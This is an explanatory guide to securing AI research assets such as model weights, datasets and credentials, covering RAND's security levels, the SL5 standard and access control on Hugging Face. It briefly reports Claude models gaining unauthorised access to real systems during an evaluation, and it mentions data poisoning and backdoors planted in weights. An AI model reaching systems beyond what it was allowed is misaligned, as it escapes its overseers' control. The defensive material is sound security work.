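# Cybersecurity for AI research organisations: access, credentials, keys and incident response for models and datasets

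## What an AI research organisation has to protect

An AI research organisation trains, adapts or tests AI models. A few are large companies that sell access to what they build; many more are university laboratories, public institutes and non-profits that work on shared or rented computers. Besides the email, payroll and laptops that any office must secure, they hold models that can cost many millions of dollars to train, the data used to build those models, records of how people have used them, the code and know-how for building the next one, and the passwords and keys that give access to all of these. Cybersecurity in AI research means preventing unauthorised access to these assets, and keeping them unaltered and usable while the research continues.

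The standard names for those aims are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can read something. Integrity means that nobody has changed it without permission or in secret. Availability means that it is there and works when someone needs it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets these objectives for AI companies that expect attacks from the most capable states. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Keeping the aims distinct is useful because a measure that serves one can harm another. For example, storing an extra copy of a model at a second site protects availability if there is a fire at the first, but puts confidentiality at greater risk because a thief could steal either copy.

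### The assets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone with the file and the matching code can run the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. Running a stolen model requires computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). It also requires knowledge of the model's architecture, or internal layout, which a thief may be able to work out from the weights. The developer can't monitor how the thief uses the model and, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security*, the thief can remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

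Few such losses are publicly known. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing models from Meta and Mistral. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025. The two statements are consistent if leaks are counted separately from break-ins. Thefts may also have gone unreported, because a company has little reason to announce one and may not notice it.

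An intruder who can alter the weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. Nobody will find it by looking through billions of numbers. *AI Integrity* (2026) therefore recommends an independent check that the model in use matches the checkpoint the organisation approved.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, often with the extra state that a training run needs in order to resume. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives checkpoint sizes for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open language model from Swiss public institutions, of about 1.2 terabytes with that state and 132 gigabytes without it. A thief would want the smaller file, but the team needs the larger one to resume training after a crash. Without it, the team loses all progress since the last good copy. That loss can be large, since the largest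 model in the first Apertus release took roughly three months and over six million hours of processor time to train, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026).

Training datasets range from public web text to hospital records. Secrecy matters little for text from the open web, which the developer never controlled. Where a hospital or a publisher supplied the data under conditions, a leak can break the law and end the collaboration. Integrity matters for all training data, because an attacker who adds examples to it can poison the model, teaching it something its makers did not intend. The harm from losing a dataset depends on what it takes to rebuild. With their best set-up, Coles and colleagues needed only about 60 node hours (a node is one computer in a cluster) to convert the whole Apertus text collection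 into tokens, so remaking the converted copy would take little compute. The original downloads are harder to replace, since web pages change and disappear.

Evaluation datasets, the questions and answers used to test a model, are small and easy to overlook. If the answers end up in the training data of a later model, its score reflects memory as much as ability, and the test is no longer useful. If someone edits the answers, the laboratory draws wrong conclusions about how good or how safe a model is, and may not find out for months.

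An inference record is a stored prompt, output or log entry from the use of a model. People type medical worries, unpublished results and sometimes passwords into prompts, so a leak can expose users more than the laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the critical assets because a rival can use them for distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. After an incident, inference records may also be the only evidence of what a user or a program did, and an intruder who can delete them can destroy that evidence.

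Research code and know-how have less clear boundaries. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A single training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the heads of the people who wrote it, and some of the most important ideas can be explained in a short conversation. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one working model straight away, a stolen technique is worth little until the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it, but it can then improve many models. Universities mostly want to publish this kind of knowledge,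 so they have more to fear from an unnoticed change to the code that spoils a year of results, or from the departure of the only student who understood how the code ran.

A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, an access token, an API key (a string that lets a program use a service) or an SSH key (a file that lets someone log in to a remote machine). Credentials have no research value, but one may be the most useful thing an intruder can find, because it can give access to all the other assets. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing models, the intruder reached internal datasets and several service credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Credentials also need protection from alteration and loss. An attacker who adds a key to the list that a server accepts can keep getting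 in after everyone has changed their passwords, and an organisation that loses the only key to its encrypted data can no longer read that data.

### One model from raw data to release

Apertus is a convenient example because its makers published how they built it. ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) led the work. Coles and colleagues describe the training of the first version, released in September 2025, and Xu and colleagues describe its 2026 successor.

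The training text for Apertus came mostly from established archives, by download or direct transfer. Programs run from inside the centre also fetched files from a great many websites, partly to check whether the owners had opted out of AI training. To internet providers, this looked like an attempt to knock sites offline, and it set off their alarms. If anyone had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists not working on Apertus would also have lost access to outside services. Even this first step therefore involves researchers, automated programs, which normally run under a service account (an identity for a program or job, not for a person), and the people whose web pages are collected.

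Researchers reach a computing cluster, a large group of linked computers, through a login node, the machine that faces the outside network. There, authentication establishes who a user is, for instance from a password and a code on a phone, and authorisation determines what that user may do, such as read a folder or start a job. People often confuse the two, but the difference matters because a user with a genuine account may still have access to far too much. Behind the login node, the data sit on a file system that many machines share. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that in most such systems the connected machines themselves enforce the access rules. A rogue machine that manages to connect therefore controls all the files.

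Training runs as a series of jobs. A researcher submits a job to a scheduler, in this case Slurm, which finds free machines and starts it. The job runs inside a container, a bundle of a program and the libraries it depends on, so that it behaves much the same on any machine. CSCS let the Apertus team bring its own containers, which the team built on images from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Containers separate programs from one another imperfectly, and Guo and colleagues list escape from a container among the threats to a cluster. Besides the researchers, the centre's engineers were also at work at this stage, and spent much of the campaign working with suppliers to find faults in drivers and network software.

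Every 250 steps the job wrote a checkpoint to a large bank of hard disks. Organisations that rent their machines often use object storage instead, a service that keeps each file as a separate object under a name and delivers it over the network to any program with the right credential. It suits files that are large and change often, but a new upload may replace the old one. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* describes the company's own object storage, which it recommends for checkpoints and logs, as mutable and without versions. Renting also means that the cloud provider's staff and systems handle the files.

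Evaluation of the first Apertus ran on a separate part of the system, which CSCS has since begun to move to Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. Kubernetes chooses where each container runs, restarts those that fail and can supply them with settings and credentials. Attackers have good reason to target it, because whoever controls it controls everything that runs on it. To prepare data for fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds, the team also relied on volunteers, who labelled samples through a web application on the centre's own infrastructure. A classifier based on an outside model, Qwen3-32B, then labelled the full dataset. In some organisations, AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, now run experiments too, and they need credentials to do it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned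 or compromised model as a distinct form of insider threat.

A model that passes its tests usually goes into an internal repository, a versioned store for models, datasets or code. Many repositories use Git, a program that records each change to a folder and can restore earlier states. Programmers use that record to review one another's changes line by line, but this works badly for models. Hugging Face's *Xet* explains that plain Git is impractical for model files because they run from gigabytes to terabytes and people cannot read them. A reviewer can see that somebody has replaced a weights file, but not what the new file will do.

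Xu and colleagues released Apertus 1.5 on Hugging Face in nine model repositories, which cover the successive stages of training. Users must accept an acceptable use policy before they can download the model. After release, the team doesn't know most of the people who use the model, but it still controls who can change the repositories. That control depends on a few accounts and tokens.

### How research differs from business computing

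An ordinary company can issue standard laptops, approve a list of programs and close an account on an employee's last day. Universities find this much harder. *Cybersecurity for Research* (LaSalle, Howell and Martinez, 2023), a NIST draft that drew on talks with more than twenty research institutions, concluded that top-down control does not work well where authority is so spread out. Front-line security work there often falls to research staff, including graduate students and outside partners who may not stay long. "Our normal operations work in a deficit of funding and people," one respondent wrote. Someone must also remember to close every account opened for a collaborator, and collaborators can come from many institutions. The report on Apertus 1.5 lists contributors from eight.

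An AI research organisation that uses a shared computer also has to protect the other users. The supercomputer that trained Apertus also serves climate and weather researchers, and converting the Apertus text into tokens put so much load on the shared storage that it temporarily degraded service for other users. That disruption was unintentional, but an attacker would have more ways to cause harm. Guo and colleagues note that users of a login node can see one another's commands and jobs, and that administrator rights on one machine may, depending on the configuration, give administrator rights on all of them. They add that many clusters do not back up users' data by default.

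Researchers also routinely run other people's files. They download models to compare with their own, datasets to test them on and code libraries to connect the two, and each download may bring in further software that nobody on the team has read. Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining package with 150 dependencies. They also observe that users of research clusters generally prioritise finding out why code has become slow over finding security weaknesses in it. A laboratory can't forbid most of this, as a business could, because it would have little left to study.

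Frontier companies have money and security staff that universities lack, but researchers at both have fairly similar habits. Thiergart said in May 2025 that model weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, and expected the practice to decline.

### Open and closed weights

Some researchers publish because a funder requires it, but most do so because that is how science works. A developer can keep a model's weights closed, so that users reach the model only through a service, or release them openly for anyone to download. On secrecy, RAND says that once a model is public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it. The developer also cannot take the model back, so it needs to ask before the release whether the model is too dangerous to share.

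The other two aims still apply after publication, and integrity matters more. If an attacker swaps the file in the official repository, everyone who downloads it afterwards runs the attacker's version and trusts it because of the name on the page. The Apertus team also published intermediate checkpoints, training code and datasets. Other groups can build on any of these, so a change to one could spread into models that the team has never heard of. The publishing credentials therefore have to stay secret, however open the rest of the project is. Unreleased models, inference records and any personal details collected through a gated download also have to stay secret.

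A laboratory may publish a model that it trained on open text and, on the same cluster, hold a version that it fine-tuned on patient records and must never release. The two sets of weights look alike on disk, and the same researchers may work on both.

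## Choosing a level of protection and assigning responsibility

Public and restricted models can sit on the same cluster, so someone has to record which is which. An organisation that buys security products before it has that record will probably protect the wrong things. It makes more sense to first list the assets, grade them, decide which attackers to plan for, choose a target level of protection, and then put one person in charge of the remaining risk.

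### Inventory, grades and owners

An inventory lists the organisation's models, datasets, inference records, code repositories and credentials. Each entry gives the location of every copy, the people and programs that can read or change it, and any contract or law that applies. Copies are the hardest part to track because a researcher may have put a checkpoint on a laptop for a demonstration, or in cloud storage for a collaborator who has since left. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* treats extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route, and estimates that even an amateur has a 20 to 40 percent chance of exploiting them at an average technology company. Researchers asked to list their copies will forget some, so it helps to also search the storage systems for large files and compare the results with their list.

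Each asset then gets a grade for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Low, medium and high are enough for most organisations. The grades depend on how much harm would result if the asset appeared on a public website tomorrow, if someone had changed it months ago and nobody had noticed, or if nobody could use it for a week. A single label such as "sensitive" doesn't work well for research, because a published model isn't sensitive in the usual sense and staff might leave it with little protection against tampering. Grades also go out of date, since an organisation may publish weights that it was keeping secret a few months earlier.

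Every asset needs an owner, usually the lead of the project that produced it, who decides who may use it. Accepting risk is a separate job, which means deciding in writing to carry on despite a known weakness. Only someone who can pay for a fix or stop the work can really make that decision, normally the director in a small institute or an executive in a company. Without a named person, the risk tends to fall to a system administrator who knows about the weakness but has no budget to fix it, or to a project lead who wants quick results and approves an exception for their own project. RAND's benchmarks include a risk register, a running list of known risks, from SL3. At SL4, the security team can also refuse compromises that other parts of the organisation want.

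### RAND's attackers, attack routes and levels

RAND wrote its 2024 framework for companies with the most advanced models, but the lower levels suit almost any organisation. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and defined each security level (SL) as the protection needed to stop the matching class. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

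| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, least privilege, access logs, software updates, backups |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a key management system, outside security reviews |
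| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access | Central weight storage, interfaces that make copying harder, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
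| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers |

A key management system holds encryption keys and uses them on request without releasing them. Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it, when ordinary encryption no longer helps. The upper levels also add redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that a capable attacker will get through some of them.

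To decide which controls belong at which level, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. An attacker can run unauthorised code, compromise existing credentials, undermine the access control system, bypass it, or exploit weaknesses specific to AI. The remaining categories are unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate.

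The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. For an attacker looking for existing vulnerabilities in the machine-learning software that a company runs, RAND puts the chance of success below 20 percent for an amateur, at 20 to 40 percent for an opportunistic professional, at 60 to 80 percent for a crime syndicate or a standard state operation, and above 80 percent for a top-priority state operation. Tricking an employee is easier, and even an amateur has a 40 to 60 percent chance. In general, a defence against a vector enters the framework at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for the three weaker classes and 3 for a standard state operation, so defences against it start at SL4.

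These figures describe one operation against an average company with roughly SL1 protection, and "success" means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily taking them. An organisation that faces many attempts can still be at high risk when the score is low. If ten independent attempts each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The scores are also rounded summaries of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers.

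The scores are also from 2024, and RAND marked seven of them as liable to change very rapidly, including those for social engineering and all five AI-specific vectors. A commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that pre-release tests of the company's Mythos 5 model showed a meaningful leap in offensive cyber capability. An organisation choosing a level now should assume that attackers with small budgets can do more than the 2024 scores suggest.

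The five classes also leave out an organisation's own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. A laboratory that runs agents should add them to its list of possible attackers, alongside careless and malicious staff.

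RAND leaves the choice of level to the organisation, but suggests weighing what the model can do, whether that threatens national security or competitiveness, and whether similar capabilities are available elsewhere. It also generally recommends completing one level before spending on the next, because strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent patching does not stop an employee from walking out with a copy of the model. SL2 deserves particular care because its threat model leaves out insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

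For frontier companies, RAND (2024) named eight urgent priorities and thought most of them achievable within about a year:

- Write a security plan against theft of the weights.
- Centralise all copies on a few monitored systems.
- Reduce the number of people with access.
- Harden the interfaces through which people use the model.
- Set up an insider-threat programme.
- Build several layers of defence.
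- Hire outside specialists to attack the system as a realistic adversary would.
- Adopt confidential computing, which RAND considered harder than the rest.

The experts argued most about how many people should have access to the model weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### Protecting techniques, and planning for SL5

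Research techniques are harder to contain than weights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework with five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Drawing on 20 experts, they list 44 attack vectors. The six new ones include former employees, people who coax information out of staff in conversation, and people who read a researcher's screen over their shoulder. A company can choose different levels for each asset, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques.

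The main defence here is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, staff informally share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with access lists and bans personal devices for AI research. By ISL5, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on protected techniques, and staff may face travel restrictions and even live on site. The experts rated several attack vectors, such as exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, as feasible even for amateurs because they depend mostly on the defender's mistakes. An institute will therefore benefit more from fixing those mistakes than from elaborate secrecy rules.

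RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. The non-profit SL5 Task Force wants frontier companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of its standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Its acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors.

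The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps NIST's wording and fills in what NIST leaves open. For example, one NIST control requires two people to authorise certain actions, and lets each organisation decide which. The overlay requires this for operations on the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, one of the two people must be a custodian from the highest of five vetting tiers. The overlay also requires, among other things, isolated systems for weights, shielded buildings that two authorised people must occupy together, and a separate holding area where outside data waits for screening.

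Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model. Current AI chips also fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, some of the memory protection depends on the main processor instead of the AI chip. The document is therefore useful as a planning list for a company that expects to need SL5, but nobody could use it yet to certify that a company has reached SL5.

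### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, drawing on Reuters, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as calling them "not even fully at Rand SL-3". A company at SL3 should be able to stop most criminals, but a capable state could probably get in.

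Anthropic and OpenAI did not dispute the rating in the replies reported by ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the required level. One gap, according to ai.rud.is, was that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

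The risk report also describes a smaller failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, although Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors could use the model without them. A rating for weight security therefore covers only part of what a company has to protect.

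The December 2026 coverage cites no confirmed theft of weights, and neither did the International AI Safety Report a year earlier. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### General frameworks and legal duties

A university laboratory or small institute needs something broader than RAND's levels, which deal with the theft of frontier weights and leave out tampering and outages. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (version 2.0, February 2024) is a good place to start. It is free and groups security work under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. However, it sets no fixed level of protection, and RAND points out that organisations using such flexible frameworks can reach very different ideas of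 what counts as secure. An institute can therefore use the NIST framework to check that it has covered every kind of security work, and RAND's SL1 and SL2 lists to decide how much to do.

Other frameworks make sense when an outside party asks for them. NIST SP 800-171, now in its third revision, applies mainly to organisations that handle certain unclassified but restricted information for the US government. RAND also includes it, or an equivalent, in SL3. ISO 27001, last revised in 2022, describes a system for managing information security that an outside auditor can certify, which may satisfy a hospital or company that wants proof before it shares data. Certification takes money and paperwork, so a laboratory can usually wait until someone asks for it. NIST also published a preliminary draft of a Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI in December 2025. It covers questions that the general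 framework doesn't, such as how to protect models and training data, but it is a poor basis for a contract while it is still a draft.

Two laws put security duties specifically on frontier developers. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce it from August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that follow it are asked to name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to RAND's definition of SL3.

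California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These are developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. SB 53 does not set a minimum level of protection, so a company could comply with a plan far too weak to stop an attack by a state. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested counting theft or malicious modification of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

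Most institutes fall far below these thresholds, but they still have duties under data protection law and their contracts with funders, hospitals and publishers, whatever the size of the model.

### What strict security costs, and what it can promise

Many researchers worry that strict security will slow their work and close it off from colleagues, and at the upper levels of protection they are right. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding on the systems that hold the most sensitive weights, and they accept that their limits on data transfer might make training one model across several sites infeasible. The measures Rosen says OpenAI and Anthropic need, including isolation from outside networks and tighter limits on what employees can see, would also slow development. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model, partly to improve security.

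The operational burden is much lower at the levels that most organisations need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that ISL1 and ISL2 add little, that the constraints become noticeable at ISL3, and that ISL4 and ISL5 would probably reshape how an organisation works. Good design can reduce the burden further. Many researchers need to run a model but not to copy its weights, and RAND expects that a restricted interface can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. Even the SL5 standard allows rapid experiments outside the most protected systems.

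Strict security also doesn't have to reduce openness, because a level of secrecy applies only to what an organisation has decided to keep secret. An institute would gain very little by keeping a model under SL4 rules until the day it published the weights. It is harder to decide whether to share a technique that would help both science and a hostile state, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which techniques to share. They found that experts generally accepted both the need for strong security and its cost, whichever they stressed, but disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost in a particular organisation. The person who accepts risk should make that judgement, with advice from the researchers who would have to work under the rules.

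Another objection is that nobody can prove that any level will stop a state. This is true, and RAND allows for it by describing an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The benchmarks rest on expert judgement and known attacks, not on trials in which companies at different levels faced the same attackers.

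Levels are still useful without such proof. Most organisations face far more criminals and careless insiders than spies, and the experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. An organisation can use the lists to find what it has missed, even though completing them doesn't guarantee security. The lack of proof matters most for a model whose theft by a state would be a disaster. The developer can't rely on any available level to prevent that theft, so it has to consider whether to train or keep such a model.

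### Six assets at a 60-person institute

Suppose an institute with 60 staff builds medical language models, publishes most of them, and works with one hospital. It grades six of its assets as follows.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | Low | High | Medium | Release lead |
| Latest checkpoint of the next open model | Medium | High | High | Training lead |
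| Model fine-tuned on patient records | High | High | Medium | Hospital project lead |
| Hospital dataset | High | High | Low | Hospital project lead |
| Inference records from a public demonstration | High | Medium | Low | Demonstration lead |
| Administrator and publishing credentials | High | High | High | Head of IT |

The checkpoint gets a high grade for availability because replacing it could take weeks of computing time. Its confidentiality grade will drop to low when it is released. The dataset gets a low grade for availability because the hospital keeps the original and can send it again. The model trained on that dataset is as confidential as the records, since a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. Each credential gets the highest grade assigned to anything it gives access to.

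The institute decides to plan for opportunistic criminals and for insiders, including people whose accounts an intruder has taken over. It chooses SL2 for everything except the published model's confidentiality, which needs no protection. Because SL2 does not cover insiders, it adds three controls from SL3 for the patient data and the model trained on it. It keeps both in one central store, requires a second person to approve any export, and has someone review access regularly. If the shared cluster can't support these controls, the patient work has to move elsewhere.

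The director then signs a short statement that the institute does not expect to stop an attack by a determined state and accepts this risk for one year. A new restricted dataset, or a model with more dangerous capabilities, would prompt an earlier review.

To check the result, someone from outside the projects picks ten large files at random from the institute's storage and looks each one up in the inventory. Each should have an entry, a grade and an owner who still works at the institute and knows about the file. If two or three of the ten fail, there are probably many more like them, and the institute should search its storage again before it spends money on anything else.

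## Giving people, jobs and agents only the access they need

Once an asset has a grade and an owner, the owner must decide who may use it and how. The usual rule, least privilege, is that each person or program gets only the access their task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Research groups tend to agree with this rule but break it, because giving a new colleague the whole project folder takes one command, while working out which parts she needs can take an afternoon.

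### From tasks to permissions

Access is easier to work out by starting from tasks rather than people. The 60-person institute that works with a hospital might list five tasks for that project: cleaning the records, fine-tuning the model, evaluating it, demonstrating it to doctors, and maintaining the machines. For each task, the project lead writes down which files and services it uses, and whether it reads, changes or deletes them. An evaluation, for instance, needs to send questions to the model and save the scores, but not to open patient records or alter the model. People usually ask for more access than they need, just in case, so it helps to run the task from a test account with only the listed permissions and add any that are missing.

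The lead then groups the permissions into roles, such as data preparer, trainer, evaluator and release lead. One person can hold several roles, but the person who trained a model shouldn't be the only one who approves its release.

Every grant of access should have an end date. For staff this could be the end of the project, and for a visiting student the last day of the visit. Access then stops unless someone renews it, instead of continuing until someone remembers to remove it. This matters most in universities, which have many outside collaborators.

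Owners should still review the list, perhaps every three months for assets with a high grade and once a year for the rest. When someone leaves, they may have SSH keys on servers, access tokens, membership of outside platforms and scheduled jobs running in their name, as well as a main account to close. The project should move those jobs to another identity before the person leaves. Otherwise a nightly evaluation stops, and somebody reopens the old account to get it working again. A move between projects needs the same steps, but people often forget them because nobody has left the organisation.

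Single sign-on, which lets people log in to many services through their employer's login system, makes it easier to remove their access. Hugging Face offers it to paying organisations and can assign permissions on the platform based on an employee's group at work.

### Roles or attributes

The procedure above is role-based access control, in which permissions belong to a role and people get them by holding that role. Attribute-based access control instead applies a rule to each request, using facts about the person, the asset and the circumstances. A rule for hospital data might let people read it only if they belong to the dataset's project, have up-to-date privacy training and are working on the restricted cluster, and the hospital's agreement is still in force. When the agreement expires, everyone loses access without anyone editing a list.

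Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against former Google engineer Linwei Ding.

Roles work well for a laboratory with a few projects and a stable team, but they become unwieldy as the conditions for access multiply. A group with 12 projects, four roles in each, and separate versions for open and restricted data would need 12 × 4 × 2 = 96 roles, which would be hard to keep up to date. A few rules based on attributes such as project and data type could replace them.

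However, those rules depend on accurate records. If nobody updates the field that says which project a person belongs to, the rule will keep admitting someone who left it a year ago. It is also harder to find out who can read a dataset, because someone has to apply the rule to every person instead of looking at a list of a role's members, and the answer may be different the next day. Most research groups would do best with a small number of roles plus two attributes, the project and the end date. More detailed rules are worth the effort where several data suppliers set different conditions.

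### Five rights over a model

"Access to the model" can mean at least five things, and a researcher rarely needs all of them.

Anyone who can read a model's weights can copy them. RAND points out that most uses don't require copying, so a service can hold the weights, accept prompts and return only the model's outputs. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more than that, but the service could run their analysis code alongside the weights and send back results up to a size limit.

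A training job needs permission to write checkpoints, but most people don't. The job has to add new files but seldom has to overwrite or delete old ones. Where the storage system can separate these permissions, the job should only be able to add files, so that a bug or an intruder can't destroy months of progress. A different identity can delete old checkpoints.

Publishing a release means making a model public under the organisation's name. The last right, changing permissions, matters most because its holder can usually grant themselves the other four. A count of the people who can read the weights should therefore include everyone who could give themselves read access.

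Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists five roles for members of an organisation on its model hub: `no_access`, `read`, `contributor`, `write` and `admin`. A contributor can create repositories and change only those, while a member with the `write` role can change all of the organisation's repositories. On paid plans, an organisation can also sort its repositories into resource groups, each with its own members and roles. A repository can belong to only one group. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, only members of a group can see its private repositories.

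The hospital project could map the five rights as follows.

| Right | Who needs it | Nearest setting on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Evaluators, doctors at a demonstration | No repository role; an account on a separate service that runs the model |
| Read the weights | The service that runs the model; a few engineers on request | `read` in a resource group for that model |
| Write a checkpoint | The training job | `contributor` in the same group |
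| Publish a release | The release lead | `write` in a separate group for releases |
| Change permissions | The head of IT and a deputy | `admin` of the group or the organisation |

The platform's roles only partly match the access that people and jobs need. No repository role lets someone run a model without being able to download it, so the institute has to set up the separate service itself. The `write` role in a group also includes the right to delete or rename any repository there, which is much more than a training job needs and is also why releases should have their own group. A laboratory without a paid plan can get some of the same separation by keeping restricted and public work in two organisations on the platform.

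Some settings give access to more people than their names suggest. A resource group can add members automatically. If an administrator chooses "all org members", that includes people whose organisation role is `no_access`. The change applies immediately to everyone already in the organisation. An outside collaborator who was meant to see only one dataset could therefore gain access to a second group without anyone choosing to add them.

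Gated repositories require people to request access before they download, but they may also restrict access less than an owner expects. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that approval is automatic by default, so anyone who shares their contact details gets in. This tells the owner who has access to the model but doesn't limit who can get it. To restrict a model, the owner must switch to manual approval, and the platform grants access only to individuals, not to whole institutions. Members of the owner's organisation may be able to bypass the gate. Hugging Face's *Document org-member gating option for gated repos* describes an option to apply it to them too, although the organisation's administrators, the repository's creator and the group's administrators still have direct access. The owner can withdraw approval later, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

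### Access for a few hours at a time

Standing access is permission that is always active. Suppose 40 people at the institute have standing permission to read the weights of the patient model. A year has 8,760 hours, so they have 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 person-hours of access a year.

Only 11 of them have opened the files in the past three months, according to the logs. Five of those only wanted to run the model, which they can do through the service. The other six need the weights, but not all the time. If each requests four hours of access twice a week for 50 weeks, together they have access for 6 × 2 × 4 × 50 = 2,400 person-hours, a reduction of more than 99 percent. Cutting the number of people reduces the total by a factor of about 7, and the time limit reduces it by a further factor of about 22.

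The risk doesn't fall by the same proportion. Time limits work best against an outsider who has taken over an account. Each of the six has active access for 400 hours a year, so an intruder arriving at a random moment would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding it active. But the intruder could wait, or request access in the owner's name. Requests should therefore require a fresh login and, for the most sensitive assets, approval by someone else.

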